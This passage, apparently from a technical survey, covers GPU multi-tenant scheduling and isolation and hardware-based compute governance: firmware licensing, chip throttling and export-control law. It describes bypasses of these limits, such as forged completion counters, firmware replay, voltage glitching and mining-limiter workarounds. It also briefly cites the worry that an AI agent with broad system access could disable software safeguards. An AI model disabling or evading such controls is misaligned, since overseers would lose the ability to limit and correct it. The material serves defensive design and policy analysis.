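
The server that Shen and colleagues suggest uses API remoting. The tenant's program uses a substitute library that sends each call to the server, and only the server can open the device. The tenant gains nothing by skipping the library, because its memory contains no hardware queue or doorbell. With XSched inside the server, every command would pass through XSched's buffers, so a tenant that submitted too many would mostly just lengthen its own list of pending work.

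In the MTRDMA experiments, asking a separate program for permission took 20 to 35 microseconds, compared with about 0.13 microseconds for a check inside the tenant's process. If a tenant had to wait that long for each of 1,000 kernel launches, one pass through a neural network would take 20 to 35 milliseconds longer. A server can avoid most of this delay by accepting launches without replying to each one, since programs don't normally wait for a launch to finish. *FLYT* (Kumar, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports a more realistic overhead for a similar arrangement, in which virtual machines reach a GPU on the same computer through shared memory. Most workloads performed within 12% to 15% of their normal level.

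The server also has to isolate tenants' kernels from each other. If it launches them all from one process, they share a context and an address space, so a hostile kernel could read or overwrite another tenant's data unless the server adds checks to the kernel's memory accesses. Liu and colleagues, who built Ghost, point out that systems such as Tally run different programs' kernels in a shared process, so a fault in one program can spread to the others. Running a separate server process for each tenant avoids this, but the GPU then has to switch between their contexts.

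With API remoting, the server can hold back a kernel's launch, but remoting doesn't shorten the kernel itself. To stop a kernel that is already running, the server needs a way to interrupt it or end the process that launched it.

### Interception in the operating-system kernel

An operator can also put the interception layer in the operating-system kernel, where the tenant can't skip or alter it. *Efficient Performance-Aware GPU Sharing with Compatibility and Isolation through Kernel Space Interception* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents Krypton, which intercepts buffers of GPU commands there and gives applications virtual GPUs. Zhang and colleagues say earlier systems isolate tenants poorly because they run outside the operating-system kernel, where one application's crash can disrupt all the others. Those systems also support only CUDA programs. Krypton needed 32.1% fewer GPUs than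 the best earlier systems, but that doesn't show how well it resists attack.

Alibaba Cloud offers a commercial product of this kind, cGPU. According to the company's *What is cGPU?*, the cGPU driver creates a virtual GPU for each container and limits the container's memory and computing power. Alibaba says this doesn't compromise performance.

Intercepting every launch in the operating-system kernel can be slow, though. In *Disengaged Scheduling for Fair, Protected Access to Fast Computational Accelerators* (2014), Menychtas, Shen and Scott found that a direct submission to an NVIDIA GTX 670 took 305 processor cycles, while entering and leaving the operating-system kernel can take thousands. They also found that, for requests lasting 10 to 100 microseconds, NVIDIA's direct submission gave 8% to 35% more throughput than an AMD driver that made a system call for every request. The two drivers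 ran different GPUs, so this is only a rough estimate of the overhead.

### Disengaged Scheduling

Menychtas and colleagues reduced this overhead by intercepting submissions only some of the time. Their prototype, NEON, is a module for the Linux operating-system kernel and works with NVIDIA's closed software without changing it. To block a tenant, NEON marks the memory page containing its doorbell as absent. The next doorbell write causes a page fault, which transfers control to the operating-system kernel. NEON can then put the process to sleep, or let the write through and block the page again. To give the tenant unrestricted access, NEON restores the page, and submissions go straight to the GPU at full speed. The tenant can't secretly get another doorbell, because that requires a call to the operating-system kernel.

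One of NEON's schedulers gives each tenant a turn of 30 milliseconds. Only the tenant whose turn it is has a working doorbell. When the turn ends, NEON blocks the tenant, waits for its outstanding work to finish and records any overrun. Once a tenant's overruns add up to more than a full turn, NEON skips that tenant's next turn.

Suppose a tenant's kernels last 27 milliseconds, and it starts two in each 30-millisecond turn. The second finishes 54 milliseconds after the turn began, an overrun of 24 milliseconds. In the long run, the tenant misses four of every nine turns. The five it takes last 270 milliseconds in total, the same as nine ordinary turns. Long kernels therefore give the tenant no extra time overall, although other tenants may still have to wait for each one to finish.

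Because NEON steps in only between turns, this scheduler slowed programs running alone by at most about 2%, whereas intercepting every submission slowed some by up to 40%. But the GPU can sit idle when the tenant whose turn it is has no work. When one of two programs was idle 80% of the time, the scheduler lost 34% of the efficiency of direct access.

Another scheduler, called Disengaged Fair Queueing, avoids most of this waste by letting several tenants submit work at once. It keeps a running total of each tenant's GPU use and updates the totals as follows:

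1. It blocks all new submissions and waits for the GPU to finish its current work.
2. It lets each active tenant use the GPU alone for up to 5 milliseconds and measures the average length of its requests.
3. It uses these averages to estimate each tenant's share of the previous period, and adds that time to the tenant's total.
4. It blocks any tenant that is too far ahead and gives the others free access for a period several times as long as the measurements took.

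The estimate works because the GPU usually takes one request from each busy queue in turn. If one tenant's requests average 300 microseconds and another's average 100, the first tenant is probably getting 75% of the time. The scheduler blocks a tenant if its total GPU time exceeds the lowest active tenant's total by at least the length of the coming period. For example, if two tenants have totals of 400 and 340 milliseconds and the next period will last 50, the scheduler blocks the first, because the second can reach at most 390 even with the GPU to itself.

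Disengaged Fair Queueing slowed programs running alone by at most 5%, and it lost almost no efficiency when one program was mostly idle. It also shared the GPU much more fairly than the hardware did. When programs had direct access to the GPU, a compression program slowed more than tenfold beside a program that sent long requests. Under the scheduler, the compression program took about twice as long as it did alone, as expected when two programs share a GPU.

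Menychtas and colleagues claim that both schedulers ensure fair sharing even among adversarial programs, but none of their test programs tried to defeat the scheduler. The claim is more convincing for fixed turns, because every other tenant is blocked and NEON counts the full overrun against the tenant responsible. With fair queueing, a tenant could submit short requests while NEON was measuring and long ones afterwards. Menychtas and colleagues suggest making the measurement times more random to prevent this.

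Both schedulers also detect that work has finished by reading a counter in memory that the GPU shares with the application. A tenant who forged this counter could make a long kernel appear finished, and NEON might then count the overrun against another tenant. Menychtas and colleagues acknowledge the problem and expect a production system to query the GPU directly. AMD's Linux driver now keeps such values where a user queue can't change them, so this weakness is fixable.

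NEON's method of blocking is also less necessary on newer GPUs. A driver like Ghost's can take a tenant's context off the runlist, which stops work already in the hardware queue as well as new submissions. NEON had to either wait for the queued work to finish or end the process. But giving tenants direct access and stepping in occasionally remains useful, because intercepting every launch still takes time.

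### Long kernels and missing stop checks

A hostile tenant can defeat inserted stop checks by putting an endless loop between two of them, or by writing a kernel that the operator's software can't safely split. If the tenant's kernels can write to the GPU memory where XSched keeps its stop flag, they could also clear the flag. A priority that depends on these checks then fails, because urgent work has to wait for the kernel to finish. A quota or budget can still be enforced if the kernel does finish, because the operator can deduct the overrun.

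To stop kernels that never finish, NEON ends any process whose request runs past a set limit. The driver then frees that process's GPU resources. When tenants take fixed turns, NEON can easily identify the process to end, because only one tenant had access. Menychtas and colleagues had no documented way to stop a single request. They say only that the driver's clean-up "appears to work correctly on modern GPUs".

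The time limit for terminating a kernel has to be longer than any legitimate kernel takes. The language-model training job in the Berth experiments had a command lasting 382 milliseconds, so a limit of 100 milliseconds would kill that job. A limit of one second would let it run, but urgent work could then wait a second behind a hostile kernel. Forced termination can therefore enforce a quota or a budget in device-hours, but it can't guarantee that chat requests start within 10 milliseconds.

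Ending the process may not be enough, because the tenant can start another. Suppose the limit is one second and a new process takes a second to start. A tenant who keeps launching kernels that never finish would still occupy the GPU half of the time. To prevent this, the operator has to count the overrun against the tenant's budget, so that it carries over to the tenant's next process. The operator could also refuse to create new contexts for that tenant.

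Hardware context switches solve the problem with much less disruption. An endless kernel uses up its own time slices, and other tenants still get theirs. With 2-millisecond slices and 50-microsecond switches, the GPU loses about 2.4% of its time to switching, and nobody has to decide how long a legitimate kernel may run. Quotas and budgets then remain enforceable, and the driver can protect urgent work by removing the hostile tenant's context from the runlist. But this requires a chip that can interrupt arbitrary code, so on a TPU the operator still has to rely on a time limit.

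### Extra time slices from extra processes

On a GPU that gives every process its own time slices, a tenant can get more time by starting more processes. Per-process quotas don't prevent this, and other tenants' urgent work waits longer. The operator can enforce a device-hour budget only by adding up the use of all the tenant's processes.

Menychtas and colleagues found a similar problem with queues. A physics simulation that used separate queues for computing and graphics shared the GPU with a test program that used only one. If Disengaged Fair Queueing had divided the GPU equally, each program would have taken about twice as long as it did alone. The simulation took only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long, while the test program took 2.3 to 2.7 times as long. A scheduler that assumes one queue per program can therefore give a program too much time, even when the program isn't attacking it.

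A tenant can also use up the GPU's queues. After Menychtas and colleagues created 48 contexts on the GTX 670, with two queues each, no other application could use the GPU. They propose limiting each application to C queues, so that at most D / C applications may use a GPU with D queues at once. With 96 queues and a cap of four, that is 24 applications. But one tenant could still take all 24 places by starting 24 applications, so the operator should apply the cap per tenant.

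To group processes by tenant, the operator needs an identity that the tenant can't change. MTRDMA uses the process's control group, a Linux label that the operator assigns. When Wang and colleagues had a process claim another tenant's name, MTRDMA still counted its usage against the right tenant. They also tested whether a tenant could exceed its quota through a second process. The tenant had used 10 of its 12 queues, and when the second process requested three more, it got only two.

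Child processes can complicate this accounting because a child can inherit its parent's access to the device, and the parent's queues then remain after the parent ends. If the operator stops counting those queues against the tenant when the parent ends, the tenant can create more. In a test without protection against this, a tenant accumulated 17 leftover queues over ten generations of processes before the cap stopped it. MTRDMA now counts the queues against the tenant until the operating-system kernel confirms that they are gone. A GPU scheduler would need a similar rule for contexts that remain after the process that created them ends.

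Even with correct quotas, a tenant can waste GPU time by running many processes. Suppose two tenants are each entitled to half of an A100, and the operator divides each tenant's 2 milliseconds per round among its processes. With one process each, the GPU switches processes twice per round. At the earlier estimate of 59 microseconds per switch, it loses about 3% of its time. If one tenant starts nine processes, the GPU switches ten times per round and loses about 13%. Both tenants still get equal shares, but each gets less work done. The operator can limit the number of processes or deduct the extra switching time from the tenant that causes it.

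### Whether writing the kernel is enough to escape

A tenant who writes their own kernel can make it run forever, leave out stop checks, or behave differently when the operator is measuring it. Any limit that relies on the kernel to stop itself or to report accurately what it is doing can therefore fail.

Kernel code alone can't lengthen its time slice, create a new context, put its own context back on the runlist, or keep its process alive after the operating system has ended it. If a trusted party controls all of these, the tenant can decide how to use its GPU time but not how much it gets.

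Suppose a tenant has a budget of 100 device-hours on one GPU, and a trusted server submits all of its work. The tenant launches an endless kernel. The server doesn't need to analyze the kernel's code to detect that its process still occupies the GPU. After 100 hours, the server ends the process and rejects further work from the tenant. If ending the process takes a minute, the tenant exceeds its budget by about 0.02%. False progress reports from the kernel make no difference, because the server uses its own clock.

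This argument is weaker for a budget in FLOP, because the server can't rely on the tenant to report its operations accurately. The server can still charge every hour at the chip's peak rate, but this puts honest tenants at the same disadvantage as when a cluster scheduler does it.

Keeping a tenant within its limit also doesn't guarantee that other tenants get their work done. In the attack on the load/store unit, a process with very few threads greatly slowed a kernel on the same SM. An operator who runs hostile tenants at the same time therefore has to limit their time and give them separate SMs.

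The trusted party also has to control every way to submit work. AMD's newer queues let the GPU submit work to itself, and blocking a doorbell in the host's page tables, as NEON does, might not stop this. Menychtas and colleagues warn that if devices other than the processor had a path to the accelerator, a scheduler would have to control that path too. Removing the queue from the hardware scheduler's list is safer, because it stops the queue's work wherever it came from. Shen and colleagues note that some programmable network processors and FPGAs can start tasks without the host. XSched can't schedule these tasks from the host, so they suggest putting XSched in the device's control unit.

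Wang and colleagues' MTRDMA excludes virtual machines in which the tenant's operating system controls the device directly, because host software can't intervene there. Host software also can't intervene when an accelerator is assigned to a virtual machine in this way. The provider can still limit device-hours by taking the whole accelerator away, but it can't set priorities among the programs inside the virtual machine.

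### Bugs in the driver and the isolation

All of this depends on the software and hardware separating the tenant from the trusted party working correctly. GPU drivers are large and complex, and much of their code runs with full rights in the operating-system kernel. A tenant with direct access has to call this code to create contexts and allocate memory. If a bug lets the tenant run its own code in the operating-system kernel, it can change its time slices, erase its recorded use or turn off the limits.

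API remoting reduces this risk because the tenant no longer calls the driver. But the server still processes the tenant's requests and runs its kernels, so a bug in the server could give the tenant the server's access to the device. The accelerator's memory protection also has to work, because a kernel that can write outside its own address space may be able to change another tenant's commands or the records that show when work has finished.

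The operator's records need protection too. In the MTRDMA tests, tenants could write to the shared record of how many queues each tenant had. One tenant falsely raised another's count to its quota, which blocked the victim's next request in four of five trials. MTRDMA corrected the count within about a second, but a determined attacker could keep changing it. Wang and colleagues moved the quotas themselves into memory that tenants can only read. A compute budget would need the same protection, because the operator can't tell when a tenant has used it up without a reliable running total.

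Wang and colleagues describe a known weakness in their sandbox. A tenant may be able to change a request after the sandbox checks it but before the device opens. The sandbox can prevent this by opening the device itself and handing over the result. They describe MTRDMA as a way to contain excessive use of resources, not as a security boundary.

An operator can't prove that a driver has no bugs, but it can enforce some limits from outside the machine that runs the tenant's code. A cluster scheduler on another computer can record when it granted each accelerator and when the grant should end. If the tenant takes over the host's operating system, the operator can no longer rely on that machine to end the job, but the scheduler still has the end time, and the operator can cut the machine's power when that time comes.

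## Firmware limits on the machine's owner

If a tenant takes over a machine, the operator can still cut the power. No one else can do that when the limit applies to the machine's owner. A government might let a chip maker sell accelerators abroad only if buyers can't run them beyond an agreed amount, or two rival states might agree to cap their training runs. In either case, the limit has to work inside the chip.

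### Why controls on the host fail

An owner can remove every host control described so far with ordinary administrator tools. They can start programs without XSched's libraries, delete the quotas from the cluster scheduler, and compile NVIDIA's open-source driver without the code that gpu_ext or Ghost added. A hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, can restrict a tenant's operating system, but the owner can start the computer without it. The owner can also move the accelerator to a computer that never had this software.

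The owner can get around signed usage records by restoring an old one. Suppose a program on the host counts device-hours and signs its total so that nobody can alter it. The owner copies the disk when the total is 10 hours, runs the chip for another 80, and then restores the copy. The signature is still valid because the program did sign a total of 10 hours. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, warns of this replay attack, which works against any record in memory that the owner can rewrite.

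O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, have similar doubts about the management software that NVIDIA supplies for clusters. The software can already show in detail how a cluster's chips are connected, but they think it is unclear whether a regulator could use it to enforce restrictions, because owners might find cheap ways around it. Such software may be enough to restrain an owner who would spend little on cheating and is afraid of being caught. It is much weaker against an owner who would spend heavily to cheat in secret, and useless against one who doesn't mind being caught.

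### What signed firmware changes

An owner can replace the driver because the chip doesn't check who wrote it, but many chips do check their firmware. The vendor signs each release with a secret private key. At start-up, the chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't create new signatures. This check is called secure boot. If the owner changes even one bit of the firmware, the signature no longer matches and the chip won't start. According to NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 NVL, which Petrie quotes, a separate security device checks the firmware before the GPU can boot.

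Secure boot alone would still let the owner install an old release, because the vendor signed that one too. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that can only go up, for example a row of fuses that the chip can blow but never repair. Suppose release 7 has no usage limit and release 8 adds one. Once the counter reaches 8, the chip permanently rejects release 7. But the counter doesn't rise on its own, so an owner who never installs release 8 can keep using release 7.

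An outsider therefore needs to know which firmware a chip is running, and attestation can show this. The outsider sends the chip a random number. Using a private key unique to that chip, the chip signs a report containing its firmware version, the state of its counter and the random number, which shows that the report is new. The outsider checks the signature against the vendor's list of public keys. Attestation can't force an owner to respond, so someone has to decide what happens if the owner doesn't, such as an inspection or a refusal to sell the owner more chips.

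All three protections depend on keys in the hardware. If the owner could replace the vendor's public key, the chip would accept firmware signed by the owner, and that firmware could ignore the counter. If the owner could read the chip's private key, they could use an ordinary computer to sign false reports in the chip's name. The vendor must also protect its own signing key. Petrie notes that a thief with this key could make modified firmware look genuine, and that an employee could hide a back door in an official release.

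### The Lite Hash Rate limiter

NVIDIA has already used code of this kind to limit what people could do with graphics cards they owned. In February 2021, it announced that its new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect features of the algorithm for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut mining speed by about half. Miners were buying cards that NVIDIA wanted to sell to gamers, and it offered miners a separate line of processors instead. NVIDIA said that the driver, the chip and the card's firmware had to authenticate each other, so the limit didn't depend on the driver alone.

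The limit on the first cards lasted only weeks. In March 2021, NVIDIA released a test driver that lifted it in some configurations, and said the driver included internal development code by mistake. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but owners who already had a copy could keep using it. In May, it extended the limiter to new versions of other cards under the name "Lite Hash Rate" and began shipping RTX 3060 cards that needed a later driver. By August 2021, a mining program could recover about 70% of the unrestricted speed on the newer cards. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that it said restored full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining that September.

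The March mistake could happen just as easily with AI chips. The cards accepted the test driver because it had NVIDIA's signature, which proves only where the code came from. A vendor that wants to limit owners has to keep the limit in every release it signs, and rollback protection can't remove a faulty release from a chip whose owner refuses later updates.

The later mining programs worked on cards with NVIDIA's official software, so they seem to have avoided triggering the limiter without forging a signature. AI training would probably be harder to recognise than mining. Ethereum miners all had to compute the same public algorithm, because the network rejected any other answer, but an AI developer can change the model, the number format or the order of the work and still get a useful result. O'Gara and colleagues suggest looking for signs of large training runs, such as the number of chips,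 steady high throughput and patterns of communication, but they point out that an owner could disguise the work with irrelevant computation or spread it across several data centres.

AI companies also have different incentives from miners. A miner with one card profited from any speed that card recovered, whereas the largest training runs need thousands of chips, and a bypass that crashed some of them could ruin the run. The companies are also easier to find and punish than individual miners. But a successful bypass would be worth far more to them, and perhaps to a government behind them. Even a partial bypass could be enough. If a limiter halved the speed of a 100-day training run, the run would take 200 days. A bypass that restored 70% of full speed would shorten it to 143 days.

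### Offline licensing

Offline licensing limits a chip by counting all its work, so it doesn't need to recognise AI training. A regulator gives each chip an allowance in a small signed file, the licence, and the chip stops when it has used the allowance up. Someone can carry the file over on a memory stick, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. Two reports in January 2024 proposed the idea, and Petrie then worked out a minimal version that a vendor might deliver as a firmware update.

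Each licence contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits. After secure boot, the chip does the following:

1. It looks in its memory for a licence. It accepts one only if the identity number is its own, the licence number is higher than any it has used before, the allowance is a sensible amount, and the regulator's signature is valid.
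2. It permanently records the licence number as used.
3. It adds the allowance to a meter and starts work.
4. It subtracts clock cycles from the meter as it runs. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The chip checks the signature with the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware, so the owner can't swap in a different key without invalidating the vendor's signature. The chip records the licence before filling its meter, because otherwise the owner could cut the power between the two steps and use the same licence again.

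Suppose a chip runs at 1 billion cycles a second and receives licence number 8, which allows 86.4 trillion cycles, or exactly 24 hours:

| Event | Highest licence number used | Trillion cycles left |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accepts licence 8 | 8 | 86.4 |
| Chip runs for 10 hours | 8 | 50.4 |
| Owner submits licence 8 again, and the chip rejects it | 8 | 50.4 |
| Owner switches the chip off and on | 8 | 0 |
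| Chip accepts licence 9 | 9 | 86.4 |

The owner loses 14 hours of allowance by switching the chip off. To preserve the allowance, the chip would need memory that it can rewrite but the owner can't, and Petrie doesn't assume that chips have any. The chip can store the highest licence number in the same kind of fuses as the firmware counter, but it may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip has 100 spare fuses and uses one for each licence, each licence has to last about 18 days to cover a five-year life. A chip that restarts every week would use up its 100 fuses in less than two years.

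Petrie's alternative needs no such record. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a new random number. The regulator signs the request, which allows the chip a set amount of use. An old reply can't be reused because it won't match the new number, but the chip can't restart until the regulator answers.

### What the counter measures

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they roughly measure time. A limit on cycles also sets a maximum for a compute budget in FLOP. If the chip in the example can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, or 1 million per cycle, one licence covers at most 8.64 × 10^19 operations. At 40% utilisation, the chip would perform about 3.5 × 10^19. Running the chip at half the clock speed doubles the licence's life but doesn't change the maximum.

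The meter must count the clock that drives the arithmetic units. If it counted a separate fixed-rate clock, an owner could speed up the arithmetic units and do more work on each licence. A chip usually has several clocks, and Petrie suggests comparing them to detect tampering.

O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities a chip could count, including arithmetic operations, data moved to and from memory, data exchanged with other chips, and energy. A narrower count can be easier to avoid. For example, a meter for floating-point arithmetic would miss integer matrix multiplications. They think counting several quantities would make tampering harder and let a regulator adapt if training methods changed. They also describe a gentler penalty, in which a chip without a licence runs at reduced speed.

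Because the meter is in the chip, an owner can't avoid it by splitting a job between accounts. The 64-chip, 24-hour training job described earlier would still use 64 of these licences. A regulator could limit an owner's total computation by limiting how many licences it issued for that owner's chips. But a licence doesn't show what the chip did, so the regulator couldn't enforce a separate budget for one project.

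Owners could save licences in case the regulator later stops issuing them. A chip with 50 saved 24-hour licences could run for another 50 days. Petrie proposes that the regulator, before issuing more licences, demand attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones.

### How far firmware can be trusted

Petrie roughly estimated, without access to any vendor's designs, that a vendor could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. His evidence that the H100 is suitable comes from NVIDIA's product brief, which mentions secure boot and rollback protection but not how much protected memory is free.

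An owner with a laboratory could also attack the chip physically, for example by interfering with the wires that carry the meter's signals. Petrie accepts that a firmware update can't prevent this, but argues that such attacks may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. O'Gara and colleagues are more cautious and call for much more research on tamper resistance before governments rely on these mechanisms. Engineers have mostly designed chip security to protect the user's secrets from others, but here the user may be the attacker and can work on the chip undisturbed.

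Chips already in use are another problem, since their owners have no reason to install firmware that limits how they can use them. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. Neither incentive would persuade someone who has smuggled chips and doesn't plan to buy more through official channels.

O'Gara and colleagues cite a simpler kind of licence that Intel already sells. Intel On Demand requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. A vendor can therefore lock parts of a product its customer owns, but Intel's customers have less to gain from breaking the lock than a state that wants to train a forbidden model.

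### Laws and products in late 2026

The US Chip Security Act comes closest to requiring something of this kind, but it deals with where chips are, not how much they compute. The May 2025 text of the *Chip Security Act* (US House of Representatives, 2025) included a study of further mechanisms to "prevent, hinder, and detect" unauthorised use. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed a version for the annual defence bill in June 2026. It would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to require that exported data-centre AI chips have a mechanism for verifying whether anyone has illegally diverted them. On-site audits or regular statements from a trusted company could count, so the chip itself might need no new function. The requirements wouldn't apply to chips inside the United States.

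Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, that the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed approved adding the Act to the final defence bill on 3 December 2026. The sources said the text had changed little. Congress still had to pass the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

Huizenga's text would allow a location check based on attestation. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. A server in Kuala Lumpur could use this to confirm that a chip hadn't gone to the Chinese mainland. The owner can delay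 the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. To fake a nearby location, the owner would have to extract the chip's private key or relay the check through another device that held the key.

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require cloud providers outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its own product for tracking chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, but NVIDIA hasn't disclosed any penalties for providers who don't comply. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes the tool as an open-source program on the host that reads data from the GPUs and sends it to NVIDIA.

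The tool runs on the host, where the owner can delete or alter it, so its reports are only as reliable as the chip's signature on them. TecnoAndroid reports that the tool includes cryptographic attestation for NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not for the older Hopper generation. Because the tool only reads data, it can't enforce a compute budget on a GPU.

A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. A cloud provider has to enforce a rule like this by checking its customers, which a chip can't do.

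### Objections and replies

Security specialists worry that attackers would exploit the mechanisms. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises this objection to the Act and points to the bill's proposed study of mechanisms that could slow a chip or switch it off. NVIDIA's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the Act explicitly forbids all three.

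This overstates the protection in Huizenga's text, which is weaker than a ban on mechanisms such as a kill switch. It provides only that nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require them. Still, the Act requires far less than its critics fear, and a location check gives an attacker less to exploit than a remote off switch.

The reply doesn't help offline licensing, which is meant to stop chips. An attacker who stole the regulator's key could issue unlimited licences, but couldn't use the key to stop a chip that already had a licence. An attack on the licensing service would be more disruptive. If every chip had a 30-day licence, with expiry dates spread evenly and no spare licences, a week's outage would stop almost a quarter of them. Longer licences would reduce this risk, but the regulator would have to wait longer for chips to stop in an emergency. Petrie also recommends outside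 testing and rewards for people who report flaws.

The regulator might misuse its power as well. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a regulator that knew too much about how chips were used, and could restrict them too easily, might obstruct lawful business or infringe personal freedoms. A government could refuse licences to a foreign company in a trade dispute, or to a domestic critic. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two out of three. No single regulator could issue or block a licence, but two together could do either. If all three had to sign, any one could stop every chip. The licence needn't reveal what the owner computes, but a regulator could demand that information in the application.

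Customers may prefer a rival's chip to one that a foreign government can stop. Petrie responds that licensing could let vendors sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude, and for whom a limited chip may be better than none. Customers who can already buy unrestricted chips don't have this reason to accept the limit. O'Gara and colleagues caution that governments might need extremely high confidence in a mechanism before relaxing export controls in return. Huizenga's text lets the Secretary waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on US competitiveness and enough foreign chips are available without them.

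## Limits built into the chip

Signed firmware can stop an owner from rewriting a limit, but it is restricted to the circuits already on the chip. Petrie's licence meter, for example, loses its reading whenever the chip switches off, because the chip lacks protected memory. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a more direct weakness. An attacker installs altered firmware and disturbs the chip's supply voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the signature. If the chip has no protection against this, the check can wrongly pass.

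New circuits could remove some of these weaknesses. A chip maker could add protected memory for a meter, sensors that detect someone opening the package, or a component that all data has to pass through. It could also add logic that slows the chip without relying on firmware that the owner could replace. The owner can't remove a circuit by installing different software, and altering one on a finished chip takes advanced laboratory tools. But the maker can't easily correct a mistake in a circuit either, and chips already sold don't have the new circuits.

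### Slowing the memory system

Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose circuits that slow AI work without switching the chip off. They are mainly worried about an AI agent that has broad access to the computer it runs on and could disable any software safeguard. They want a control that can be adjusted gradually because a chip-wide off switch would also halt every harmless program.

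Ma and Forzani chose to restrict the memory system because AI kernels need a steady supply of data. In prefill, a language model processes the whole prompt at once, using large matrix multiplications that reuse the same data many times. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time and spends much longer waiting for data. Ma and Forzani compared ten possible controls and kept four. Three act on the L2 cache, and the fourth acts on shared memory, a small, fast memory inside each SM.

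- **L2 size.** The cache can store each piece of data in any of 16 places, called ways. A mask stops the cache from putting new data in some of them.
- **L2 delay.** A buffer holds each request to the cache for a set number of clock cycles.
- **L2 response rate.** A counter issues a credit every few cycles, and the cache has to spend one credit for each response.
- **Shared-memory ports.** Extra logic makes groups of memory banks take turns. Normally, 32 banks can each serve a request in the same cycle. At the deepest setting, only four can.

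Each control takes a level number as input, selects the matching setting and applies it within one clock cycle. The table shows how much the two phases slow down at the deepest level tested, which is an eighth of the normal resource or eight times the normal delay. The last column gives the number of flip-flops, which are circuits that each store one bit.

| Control | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode | Flip-flops added |
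|---|---|---|---|
| L2 size | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| L2 delay | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| L2 response rate | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Shared-memory ports | 63% | 17% | None |

These additions are tiny for a chip with tens of billions of transistors. The figure for the L2 delay may be too low, though, because it covers only one waiting request per section of the cache. If every request has to wait 200 cycles, a section can then accept only one request every 200 cycles, which cuts bandwidth as well as adding delay. Adding delay alone would require room for more waiting requests, but even 20 times as many flip-flops would take up little of the chip.

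Nobody has built these circuits. Ma and Forzani tested them in Accel-Sim, a program that simulates a GPU cycle by cycle, configured to resemble an A100. They ran matrix multiplications from an NVIDIA library, with sizes taken from three language models. To estimate the effect on a whole model, they added up the times of the model's five main kernels and found much the same losses. They didn't simulate training, which most compute limits are meant to restrict, but the controls that slow prefill would probably slow training too, since both rely on large matrix multiplications.

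When the shared-memory control came on during prefill, the simulated chip settled at its new speed within about 5,000 cycles, or 3.5 microseconds at the A100's clock speed. The L2 size control took about 80,000 cycles, because data already in the blocked ways remains usable until other data replaces it. That is about 57 microseconds at the same clock speed, although the paper gives it as 50 milliseconds.

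### Which programs slow down

Ma and Forzani also ran six programs unrelated to language models, including scientific and graphics programs. The three L2 controls slowed these programs far less than they slowed the language-model kernels. The same was true of the shared-memory control, except that it slowed a physics-style program that relies on shared memory. Switching off SMs and lowering clock speeds both slowed nearly everything, so Ma and Forzani rejected lowering clock speeds even though it was powerful. The six programs were NVIDIA samples run with default settings, so they are weak evidence of how the controls would affect a large climate model that uses the cache heavily.

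The controls distinguish between kinds of kernel, not between tenants. If two tenants run language models on the same GPU and one of them triggers the L2 size control, both slow down, because the mask applies to requests from every process. The shared-memory control could act on only some SMs, so an operator who had given each tenant separate SMs could use it to slow one tenant, but Ma and Forzani didn't test this.

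They also leave open what would trigger the slowdown. One option is an on-chip detector for dangerous behaviour, but this would need large advances in understanding what AI models are doing. Another is a signed message from a trusted authority, but an owner or an AI agent could keep the chip at full speed by blocking the message. A chip that slowed down unless it kept receiving messages would avoid this problem but would depend on an outside authority, as a chip with an offline licence does.

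Software might also adapt to the slower memory. Ma and Forzani argue that rewriting kernels would gain little, because the ones they tested already adjust to the hardware. But in another of their experiments, the L2 delay slowed decode for small batches of requests and had much less effect on large ones, with the change coming somewhere between 512 and 1,024 requests. A server could therefore avoid most of the slowdown by grouping more requests together, unless the authority also turned on one of the controls that slow prefill.

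Combining controls can have more or less effect than expected. Two independent controls that each halve the speed would together leave a quarter of it. Most pairs left more than a quarter because both controls restricted the same flow of data. In prefill, combining a smaller L2 cache with slower main memory left less than a quarter because the smaller cache sent more requests to main memory.

However deep the cut, a throttle limits speed and not total computation, because a slowed job can run for longer.

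### Capping arithmetic operations

A chip with a FLOP cap counts its floating-point operations and halts before the total exceeds an authorised maximum. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes such caps in its plan for a "Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt the largest training runs.

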